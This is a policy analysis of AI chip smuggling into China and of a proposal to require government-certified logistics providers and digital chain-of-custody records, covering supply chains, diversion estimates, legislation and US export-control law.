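# Certified logistics providers and chain-of-custody tracking against AI chip diversion

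## How AI chips reach buyers and where they are diverted

AI chips are processors built for the large volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Many chips reach China anyway, mostly through third countries. This is usually called diversion, which means moving a controlled chip, in transit or after delivery, to a buyer, place or use that export law forbids.

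One proposed remedy would allow only government-approved logistics companies to transport controlled chips. These companies would keep a digital record of every handover and report missing deliveries to BIS. Because the scheme covers chips in transit, its value depends on how much smuggling happens then rather than before or after.

### From the foundry to the data centre

NVIDIA, whose chips are involved in nearly all the known smuggling cases, designs its products and pays other companies to make them. In its annual report, NVIDIA (2026) lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as the foundries that produce its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one module. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the product. Most of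 this work happens in Asia, though NVIDIA has begun production in Arizona and Texas. NVIDIA generally bears the financial risk while contractors hold the goods. When the US government restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

An AI chip is of little use until a server builder mounts it in a computer, commonly with seven others. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) gives the example of a Supermicro server that holds eight H100s, the NVIDIA chip released in 2022. Builders that sell servers under their own brand, such as Supermicro and Dell, are called original equipment manufacturers. The builder normally buys the chips, so it both owns and holds them until it sells the server.

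After that, ownership and possession tend to separate. A distributor or reseller may buy the server and resell it without ever touching it, by having the builder ship it straight to the next customer. A freight forwarder arranges the transport and often files the export paperwork for the seller or buyer. Airlines, trucking companies and warehouses carry and store the cargo. None of these logistics providers owns the cargo, but only they have physical possession of it during the journey. The sales contract sets when ownership passes, which need not coincide with any physical handover.

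Possession, ownership and use can also be split among different parties once the chips reach a data centre. The data centre's operator may hold servers that belong to a cloud company, which rents out their computing power to customers who never see the machines. The operator, the cloud company and the customers can therefore each be correctly described as having the chips.

### Direct and indirect sales

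NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, divides buyers into direct and indirect customers. Direct customers buy from NVIDIA and include distributors, server builders, cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers buy through direct customers and also include cloud companies, along with smaller specialist clouds, ordinary businesses and public bodies. Sales are concentrated, with one direct customer accounting for 22 percent of revenue and another for 14 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

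The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, account for about half of NVIDIA's revenue. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other AI clouds, industry and enterprise. Revenue from the second group, which is more scattered, had nearly tripled in a year.

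The hyperscale figure sorts revenue by type of customer, so it doesn't mean that half of all chips go straight from NVIDIA to companies such as Microsoft. Cloud companies appear on both of NVIDIA's customer lists, so some of their chips probably pass through a server builder first. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026, and NVIDIA estimates that 76 percent of its data centre revenue from them traced to end customers in the United States and Europe.

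According to the same note, the end customer and the shipping address may differ from the buyer's headquarters. Sales figures by country are therefore a poor guide to where chips are. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* pointed to Singapore, which has few end users but nearly 18 percent of NVIDIA's sales. However, a billing address there is weak evidence of smuggling on its own.

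Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user, and that each transaction gives smugglers an opportunity to divert it. He also said that factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips sold abroad, so many shipments never pass through American customs.

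### What the export controls forbid

US rules allow the sale of AI chips abroad, but anyone shipping chips above certain performance thresholds to certain countries or companies must first get a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The thresholds concern a chip's total processing performance, its performance relative to its size, and how fast it exchanges data with memory and other chips.

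NVIDIA describes how US export controls on AI chips expanded. The 2022 restrictions covered its A100 and H100 chips and applied to exports to China and Russia. In October 2023 the government added more chips and more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also began to require a licence wherever the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another country on the same US list. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence even for chips that will stay in Singapore, which gives smugglers good reason to hide who owns the subsidiary. In April 2025 the government extended the controls to the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had made to comply with the earlier rules. In May it announced that it would rescind a January 2025 plan to require licences for data centre chips worldwide.

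Since then Washington has licensed some sales to China. In February 2026 BIS issued a licence for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The licence allowed only small amounts for specific customers and required an inspection in the United States before shipment. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the policy.

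A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. No logistics scheme could control this, because the chips don't move. Grunewald describes such rentals as generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, though a rule that took effect in November 2026 now requires licences for some rentals.

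Suppose a server builder in California sells fifty servers to a reseller in Singapore, which is buying them for a cloud company that will run them in Malaysia. The cloud company is the end user, because it will own or operate the chips. The consignee is whoever the shipping papers name as the recipient, which may be a different party, such as a warehouse near the airport. If the cargo passes through Taiwan on its way to Malaysia, that is transshipment, which is routine in itself. If the cloud company later sends the servers to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. US law requires a licence for this, just as it would for a direct shipment from California.

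### Three kinds of diversion

Diversion can begin at the sale, on the road or after delivery, and the difference lies in when the paperwork stops matching the facts.

When a shell or front company orders chips and poses as the end user, the paperwork is false before anything ships, and the carrier may deliver the chips exactly where it was told to. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird foresaw that many shell companies could each place small orders with distributors, or a few real cloud companies could serve as fronts and buy in bulk from NVIDIA or a server builder. They expected bulk buyers to face stricter vetting but much lower costs. Smuggling would reduce the computing power obtained per dollar by about 3 percent for bulk purchases, compared with 20 percent for scattered small orders. The cases that have since come to light follow a similar pattern. In most of them, Grunewald observes, a little-known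 company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear business use for. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed NVIDIA had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. That may well be true even if front companies bought such chips, because their purpose is to deceive the seller.

Chips can be stolen or rerouted in transit even when buyer and seller are both honest. Thieves may take a pallet, or someone at a forwarder may change the destination. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divides smuggling into four stages: procurement, customs evasion, exit from the port, and transshipment. Three of these stages concern moving goods. The paper lists 11 potential tactics in all, but the list does not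 measure how many chips each tactic diverts, and a tactic that is easy to describe may account for few chips.

In an onward shipment, the consignee receives and signs for the servers, and someone ships them elsewhere a month or a year later. Every record of the original journey can therefore be complete and accurate. Some US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented NVIDIA chips to Chinese customers, diverted chips this way. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

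Real schemes mix these types. For example, a front company that installs servers long enough to satisfy an inspector, then ships them to China, is both a false buyer and an onward shipper. Trade records seldom show which type of diversion occurred. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A customs entry for the last leg cannot show whether the first buyer was a sham, or whether the chips were ever in a data centre. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that the known diversion cases all went through middlemen. This hints at complicit buyers more than robbed carriers.

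### How many chips

AI chip smuggling is no longer seriously disputed, though its scale is far less certain. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told senators he now believes smugglers are moving computers with NVIDIA chips inside.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Older chips count for less than one and newer chips for more, so in Epoch AI's list of cases, 400 A100s come to 126 H100-equivalents, while 50,000 chips that are mostly B200s come to about 111,000.

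The estimate combines two models. The first starts with indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate channels, which together allege almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected (plausible range 10 to 80 percent). Its median is 530,000. The second model estimates sales within China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters can find the sellers. It multiplies the likely number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the likely number of chips each sells per year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. Its median is 700,000.

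CSET's figure, cited by Tavenner, is an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It probably comes from Epoch AI's work, since Epoch AI's own chip count is 466,000. These counts of physical chips are lower than the estimate in H100 equivalents because the average smuggled chip was more powerful than an H100. Epoch AI also compares its results with estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

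| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates in these rows are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based the resale side of its estimate on the CNAS method. Epoch AI took its detection rate partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had nothing closer, and the total depends heavily on that rate. If 300,000 H100-equivalents are known, the total is 600,000 if half of all smuggling is detected and 3 million if a tenth is, before any discount for false allegations. Averaging the two models also gives a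 narrower range than either gives alone, even though they draw on some of the same cases.

The documented cases are also concentrated, with Supermicro and Megaspeed accounting for roughly nine-tenths of the alleged H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts both cases, and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. News about Megaspeed since Epoch AI's April publication has been mixed. NVIDIA, which had failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in an audit, later said it had identified substantially all of them. But Grunewald relays a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unknown how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

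Customs data can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the two customs services classify goods might explain part of the gap, but its size still supports estimates in the hundreds of thousands of chips, and it covers only one route. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced individually were worth only about $13.4 million, which suggests that little of the traffic is identified by name in trade records.

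In 2023 Grunewald and Aird warned that AI chip smuggling might grow, but they underestimated how much. They estimated that hundreds of chips were smuggled that year, and thought a determined effort might smuggle 5,500 in 2025, with an upper bound of 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. It also estimates that smuggled hardware made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only around 3 percent of the world's.

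## The proposal to ship only through certified logistics providers

In the April 2024 CSIS report on the smuggling pipeline, Barath Harithas, then an adjunct fellow at the think tank, proposed shipping AI chips only through government-approved carriers. He had earlier been an official in Singapore's foreign service and a negotiator for the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says*.

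Little evidence about chip smuggling was public at the time, so researchers often reasoned from precedents, such as Russia's success in getting American chips after it invaded Ukraine. Harithas thought such comparisons depended too much on the countries involved. Instead, he looked for weak points in the supply chain, asked how a smuggler might exploit each one, and judged how likely the smuggler would be to avoid getting caught. He concluded that smuggling was probably more common than people suspected, and that the United States should decide in advance which sellers and carriers may handle controlled chips.

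### Four stages and eleven tactics

In the full text of the CSIS report, Harithas rates how likely each tactic in the four-stage pipeline is to escape detection.

| Stage | Tactic | Likelihood of evading detection |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buying through front, shell and shelf companies | Medium–high |
| Procurement | Buying surplus stock from small resellers and server builders | High |
| Customs evasion | Bribing customs officials | High |
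| Customs evasion | Using human carriers | Low |
| Customs evasion | Hiding chips in ordinary goods | Medium–high |
| Customs evasion | Hiding chips in other electronics | Medium–high |
| Customs evasion | Taking chips apart | High |
| Port exit | Using small private couriers | Medium–high |
| Port exit | Adding chips to someone else's container | High |
| Port exit | Using submersible vessels | High |
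| Transshipment | Moving chips through several countries | High |

Besides front and shell companies, smugglers may use shelf companies, which were registered years ago and left dormant, and whose age makes them look established. Even a diligent seller struggles to see through several layers of such companies, and their owners can close them as soon as anyone becomes suspicious. The other procurement tactic exploits small resellers that lack the money and experience to check customers well. Harithas had in mind the gaming chips and weaker data centre chips that the government began to control in October 2023. He didn't expect the tactic to yield many H100s, because they were too scarce for anyone to have a surplus.

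Several smuggling tactics depend on customs officials being underpaid or overworked. Harithas notes that a customs inspector earns about $553 a month in Cambodia, compared with $2,415 in Singapore, and infers that bribery is easier in poorer countries. Hiding chips among other goods works because inspectors examine few shipments closely and rely on the declared contents. But it can fail. In June 2023, Hong Kong officers X-rayed 15 containers declared as wood pulp and found integrated circuits underneath. An AI server inside the casing of an ordinary server is harder to spot, because the X-ray shows circuitry where an inspector would expect it. Taking chips apart to get them through customs ruins them, so this tactic might help someone copy a design but wouldn't add to China's computing power.

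The case for approved carriers rests mainly on Harithas's claims about private couriers. He argues that small couriers have worse scanning equipment and less training and are easier to bribe, while large logistics companies follow fixed routes, share information with customs authorities and have a reputation to lose. This is plausible, but he offers little evidence beyond a UPS job advertisement for someone to X-ray cargo.

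However, certification could make a carrier's other cargo a better hiding place. Harithas writes that drug gangs sometimes open an honest shipper's container, add their own goods and replace the seal, and accomplices remove the goods at the destination. He says this works especially well with a reputable carrier's containers, because officials inspect such carriers less. He also wants customs authorities to give faster treatment to approved carriers that submit to audits, which might make the problem worse.

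For transshipment, he invents a seven-leg journey in which smugglers pretend to lose chips at sea, divers recover them, and a buyer later acquires them at a trade show inside dummy prototypes. No known AI chip case looks much like this, but the example illustrates how each leg can bring a new owner, a new description of the goods and new officials who know nothing about the previous leg.

### Approving participants in advance

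BIS's main blacklist, the Entity List, names foreign companies and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Harithas compares this to whack-a-mole, because by the time BIS has gathered enough evidence to list a shell company, its owners can have started another. He wants regulators to move from barring offenders to deciding "who gets to play".

Preapproval requires a company to show that it is fit to handle controlled chips before it handles any, whereas a blacklist requires the government to find something wrong with a company before it can stop the company from trading. A newly formed carrier has no record to show. Approved companies also have something to lose, since BIS can withdraw their status.

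Harithas also wants controls to work before goods leave the port of origin and enter a transshipment network, because he considers it impractical to trace them after that. He doubts that BIS, which he considers understaffed, could ever police smuggling networks across dozens of countries. Customs authorities elsewhere could help, but their main job is usually to collect duties on imports. He judges seven of the eleven smuggling tactics he lists more likely in developing countries, where ports often lack good scanners and trained staff, so he prefers to offer help rather than threaten sanctions.

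Harithas is wrong that a smuggler's chance of evading detection rises with the number of steps. If each of five checkpoints has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the chips, a smuggler who must pass one gets through 80 percent of the time, but a smuggler who must pass all five gets through about 33 percent of the time. A detour helps only if it avoids a stricter check or makes the goods look less suspicious. Harithas partly allows for this, since he expects smugglers to pick the weakest ports and admits that one bad forgery can ruin an operation.

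The claim about tracing is much stronger. If investigators can match incoming goods to outgoing goods half the time at each stop, they will follow a shipment through five stops only about 3 percent of the time. A long route may therefore raise the chance that someone finds the chips by accident, but lower the chance that anyone can later work out where they went or who sent them. A custody record addresses the tracing problem, provided that the chips stay with people who maintain the record.

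Preapproval would also leave out the companies that worry Harithas most, shell companies that vanish and reappear, because they are generally buyers and he proposes to approve sellers and carriers. Buyers would still face only the seller's own checks, which he thinks shell companies are fairly likely to get past. Approving every buyer in advance would fit his reasoning better but would require a much larger and more intrusive scheme.

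### What the package would require

Sellers and carriers would first have to earn a certificate. BIS specialists and customs officials from partner countries would run workshops on US export rules, smuggling methods, customer checks and the new paperwork. Participants would then take a test, which might include multiple-choice questions, practice forms and hypothetical scenarios, and attend a refresher at least once a year. The warning signs in the sample curriculum include a steel mill that orders advanced chips, a buyer who declines installation and an unusually indirect delivery route.

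Carriers would also have to meet eight criteria, including ones on past violations, finances and staff background checks. Harithas proposes no equivalent list for sellers. BIS could revoke a seller's certificate for negligence in checking customers, but a dishonest seller could pass the test as easily as an honest one. Harithas mainly hopes to reach small resellers that break the rules out of ignorance.

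Each shipment would travel with a digital waybill, an authenticated electronic document that identifies the goods, carrier and destination. Customs officials would sign it when they inspect the cargo. Harithas presents this as a less invasive alternative to a registry of individual chips. He recalls that Intel put a serial number in its Pentium III processor in 1999 and backed down after customers objected on privacy grounds.

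Buyers would have to name an approved carrier at the point of sale, and the sale should be void if they didn't. This requirement is probably the most enforceable part of the package, because a seller can refuse to release the chips, whereas a customs officer has to find them. It would also link each sale to a carrier before the chips ship, so BIS would know whom to ask if a shipment disappeared.

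Buyers could also use only approved routes. Harithas favours direct ones, since every stop creates another opportunity for diversion. However, many legitimate shipments pass through hubs such as Taiwan and Singapore. He doesn't explain who would approve a route, or what a carrier should do when a cancelled flight forces it to send the cargo another way.

Carriers would send BIS a monthly discrepancy report listing any shipment not received within a set time, which the proposal puts at two to four weeks. BIS would use these reports to choose which sellers and other companies to inspect without warning. The agency's old computer systems could make this difficult. Export Compliance Daily reported that a month before the proposal appeared, the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, said some of them dated from the mid-2000s and used technology from the 1990s.

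Finally, the United States would set up regional units, each with two to four BIS specialists and some customs officers on loan from partner countries. An officer who noticed a suspicious shipment in a port could ask the unit for advice, and the unit would pass intelligence back to customs authorities. Harithas also wants partner countries to have modern software that would score shipments for risk and look for inconsistencies in their documents. He points out that export control cases are so rare that few officers gain experience with them. Even Germany has fewer than a hundred criminal proceedings a year.

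Harithas bases the regional units partly on a specialist Dutch customs team that can demand information from companies, enter their premises and conduct criminal investigations. The units would be weaker than the Dutch team because their American members would only advise. They would also depend on governments granting security clearances to one another's officers, which he acknowledges is necessary for sharing intelligence.

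In the earlier example, a Californian builder sells fifty servers to a reseller in Singapore for use in Malaysia. Under the package, the reseller would name an approved forwarder when it placed the order. Customs officers would sign the waybill along the way, and if the servers reached the consignee's warehouse on time, the forwarder would have nothing to report.

Harithas doesn't specify whether the reseller's sale to the cloud company needs another waybill, or whether a certified carrier must take the servers from the warehouse to the data centre. If the rules end at the first delivery, the consignee can send the servers on to Shenzhen with any carrier. If they cover every later move, they will bind companies that have never dealt with an American seller.

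### How far the reasoning holds

Harithas describes his findings as mostly qualitative, and the ratings are best read as one person's informed judgement, since they don't come from seizure rates, test shipments or a count of cases. They also don't clearly support his claim that detection gets harder from the first stage to the last. Each of the four stages has at least one tactic rated high, and the procurement stage, where he thinks intervention works best, has none rated below medium–high.

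Many of his examples, including the submarines and the tampered containers, come from drug trafficking. This comparison draws too much attention to borders and concealment, and too little to false buyers. Cocaine is illegal almost everywhere, so traffickers have to hide it all the way. A chip smuggler can have chips delivered openly, because selling them is legal in most countries, and needs to hide only who will end up with them. Chips are small and valuable like drugs, and he calculates that 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box, but buyers tend to want complete servers, which are much bulkier.

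Later evidence supports Harithas more on the scale of smuggling than on its methods. Epoch AI found that the chips in indictments and press investigations alone came to about a quarter of the computing power that China had acquired legally or made itself. The most important methods seem to be the more ordinary ones on his list. C4ADS identified transshipment through Southeast Asia and complicated corporate ownership as active pathways, both of which are among his eleven tactics. It also found that universities were acquiring restricted chips, which he doesn't mention. One of the two largest alleged schemes involves Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, Harithas's example of a country whose officials are hard to bribe.

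He expects discrepancy reports to help expose front companies, and they would if a front company had its chips sent somewhere other than the stated address. But a front company posing as a real customer usually wants the delivery to arrive, and a successful delivery produces no report. Honest companies would trigger reports whenever their cargo was late or lost. The reports are much better suited to detecting theft and rerouting in transit, which seem to account for a small part of chip diversion.

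Harithas acknowledges the scheme's limits. He expects determined smugglers to forge or alter waybills, and shell companies to pass tougher checks and hire private couriers. He thinks export controls always fail to some degree, so policy is about "defining the level of failure that is acceptable". That is a reasonable standard, but he never says what level would be acceptable. Without a target for the number of chips diverted, or for how much more smugglers should have to pay, BIS could run the scheme for years without knowing whether it had worked.

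### Earlier and later versions

Concern about freight forwarders is older than the AI chip controls. McGlinchey argued in *Oversight of Third Party Logistics Providers*, a 2018 thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, that logistics companies were a poorly regulated gap in export control. He worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigates illegal exports, and used banking as his model for oversight. Transport companies had no duty like that of American banks, which must file a suspicious activity report when they notice a transaction of $5,000 or more that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing. Financial institutions filed about 960,000 of these reports in 2016.

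McGlinchey wanted logistics providers to file such reports too, with confidentiality and limited liability for those that did. To make them take part, he would have tied participation to the licence that many of them need from the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping. About 6,500 companies held a licence or registration at the time, and a tenth of them handled roughly 90 percent of the trade. This kind of licensing already resembles preapproval. But foreign companies serving US ports could operate without a licence, and an ocean shipping licence is of little use against a forwarder that sends servers only by air.

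His reports would differ from Harithas's in how much judgement they require. A discrepancy report requires none, because it depends only on whether the consignment arrived in time. A suspicious activity report depends on an employee noticing something odd, such as a small trading company that keeps receiving AI servers at a rented warehouse. Suspicious activity reports are therefore less reliable, but they can reveal a false buyer even when every delivery arrives. A scheme could require both kinds of report.

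McGlinchey also pointed to what US rules call a routed export, in which the foreign buyer chooses the American forwarder. The forwarder then becomes the exporter for licensing purposes and may depend on information from a supplier with which it has no contract. Smugglers naturally avoid forwarders with good compliance departments. Harithas's scheme would address this by letting buyers choose only from an approved list.

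The thesis summarises 15 cases that involved at least one logistics provider, but McGlinchey warns against drawing statistics from them because they are an incomplete selection of egregious cases. In one, prosecutors alleged that a Canadian company had industrial goods shipped from Ohio to Dubai and other places, where a different forwarder sent them on to Iran, sometimes in new packaging. Certifying only the first forwarder would not have stopped this.

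Others had suggested different controls. In 2023, for example, Grunewald and Aird had recommended a chip registry and stronger checks by exporters. In a later essay, CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, Harithas again called for certified sellers, digital waybills and approved carriers, but he left out the regional units and wrote more generally about working with allies.

In the essay, Harithas also ranks chipmaking equipment above chips as a target for enforcement. He thinks the main test of export controls is whether they keep China from making advanced chips at scale. Equipment is also much easier to control. NVIDIA shipped more than a million leading-edge chips in 2023, while the Dutch company ASML sold 53 of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. He writes that each machine costs $350 million, fills 13 truck-sized containers and needs long-term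 support from the manufacturer.

By comparison, he sees chip controls as at best a way to raise China's costs in the short run. This is compatible with the 2024 proposal, which contained no promise to stop all smuggling, but it weakens the case for using much of BIS's limited staff time on carriers. But if smuggled hardware made up about a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, the short run probably matters too.

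### What governments have adopted instead

No bill, BIS rule or official report from 2025 or 2026 is known to have adopted the carrier requirement. Most proposals since 2024 would place duties on exporters, call for closer scrutiny of customers, or aim to establish where chips are after delivery.

A report by CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS use its existing powers to make companies report certain sales and movements of AI chips, which would create something close to a custody record. Companies would have to report when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location and a foreign party or place was involved, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Exporters would have a month from the start of the transaction to report it. Because the requirement would cover resales as well as shipments,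 it could reveal some suspicious chains of ownership that a discrepancy report would miss. But the information would come from the trading companies themselves, and the proposal would not restrict who carries the goods.

BIS has used preapproval at an earlier point in the supply chain. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. In January 2025 BIS introduced a rule under which foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are subject to control, with exceptions that include chips from approved designers. It later extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to December 31, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS is therefore willing to keep a list of trusted companies, but this list covers the foundry's customers,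 the parties most likely to be fronts.

BIS's rules on finished chips have also concentrated on customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licences to send H200-class chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), applicants must, among other things, submit their ultimate customer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November BIS put new limits on sales to data centres run by third parties and required licences for five more countries.

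The main proposal in Congress has been the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. That July, the White House also raised the possibility of requiring exporters to use location-tracking features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the act in March 2026. Under that version, BIS would require exporters to adopt security measures such as site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, and would need the equivalent of 10 more employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

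One draft of these measures, published by the House Rules Committee, includes a duty similar to Harithas's discrepancy report. Anyone with an export licence for AI chips would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that the chips were in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The advantage of this duty is that it would continue after delivery. But it would fall on the licence holder, who may not hear about a problem, whereas a carrier at least knows whether it has delivered the goods.

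Custody records would still be useful alongside location checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that checks built into the chips reveal little during shipping and storage, before installation. Certified carriers could track the chips during that period. This purpose is narrower than the one Harithas had in mind, but easier to defend.

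The Chip Security Act may soon become law in some form. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026. The bill takes language from the act and two other export control bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Bipartisan criticism of Jensen Huang and of NVIDIA's compliance had helped win support for the package, as The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports.

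An earlier version for the same bill, Michigan congressman Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would leave BIS some room to involve carriers. It lists audits, attestations and location checks, and also allows other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A record of certified carriers could form part of such a mechanism, but it would be unlikely to qualify on its own because it can't show where a chip went after the last recorded delivery.

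## The legal power to require it, at home and abroad

BIS could probably require certified carriers for AI chip shipments without new legislation. It has broad authority over exports, and the courts give it unusual freedom in using that authority. Its position is weaker abroad because many AI servers never enter the United States. The scheme would therefore depend on foreign carriers that may never deal with BIS and on customs officers who answer to other governments.

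### What exporters and forwarders already have to do

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, apply to everyone who takes part in exporting a controlled item. A company may delegate the work to a forwarder, but under BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, delegating doesn't by itself relieve the company of responsibility.

An exporter or its forwarder declares a shipment by filing Electronic Export Information in a government database, the Automated Export System. BIS's *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices* explains that a forwarder needs written authority from its client to file, and must obtain any missing details, including the item's export classification and the licence or exemption that allows the shipment. The forwarder must also resolve mismatches between the invoice and its instructions, correct the filing if the facts change, and keep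 the shipping documents, licences and correspondence, generally for five years. If the shipment has a licence, the forwarder must make sure the transport is consistent with it.

Many of the records needed for a chain of custody therefore already exist, but separate companies hold them. BIS's list of duties doesn't include confirming that the goods arrived, so Harithas's discrepancy report would be a new obligation. Checking the parties against government blacklists is only a recommended practice, but a forwarder that skips it takes a risk, because shipping to a blacklisted company without the necessary licence is illegal whether or not the forwarder checked.

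The guidance also tells forwarders to watch for warning signs, some of which would fit a front company. For example, the consignee's usual business may have no use for the goods, its address may be a private home, or a company in a third country with no apparent connection to the deal may be paying for the shipment. In May 2025 BIS published further guidance on the diversion of AI chips, with more warning signs and suggested checks on new customers. Reporting another company's violations to BIS is voluntary, whereas McGlinchey wanted to require forwarders to report their suspicions.

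The Census Bureau's *Combating the Fear of Routed Export Transactions* (2017) explains that responsibilities can shift in the routed exports that worried McGlinchey, where the buyer's forwarder also files the declaration. Suppose the Singaporean reseller in the earlier example hires its own American forwarder to collect the fifty servers from California. The builder is still the exporter and must work out whether the sale needs a licence, unless the reseller agrees in writing to take on that responsibility. If the reseller agrees, its forwarder becomes the exporter. A front company can therefore choose the firm responsible for checking whether it is a front. Harithas's approved list would narrow that choice. BIS could also forbid sellers of AI chips to give up the responsibility, which would be simpler and wouldn't require it to certify anyone.

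### Liability without knowledge

A carrier often can't tell that a shipment is illegal. In May 2026, BIS reaffirmed that exporters need a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A forwarder who sees a Singapore address on the papers may not know who owns the subsidiary there.

BIS maintains that it can fine the forwarder anyway. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet" a violation. BIS treats this as strict liability, meaning it doesn't have to prove that the carrier knew about the violation.

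FedEx challenged this position after paying two penalties. In 2011 BIS accused it of six violations over shipments to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China, and FedEx paid $370,000. In 2017 BIS accused it of 53 more violations over aircraft parts and equipment sent to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the listed name, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx paid $500,000, or about $9,400 per alleged violation, and agreed to outside audits.

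FedEx then sued and lost. The district judge, John Bates, called carriers "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to cope with the export rules, and thought it reasonable to hold them to a higher standard than occasional customers, according to International Trade Insights' *D.C. Federal Judge Rules EAR Does Not Infringe FedEx's Rights* (2020). On appeal, FedEx argued that nobody can aid or abet a violation without knowing about it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022).

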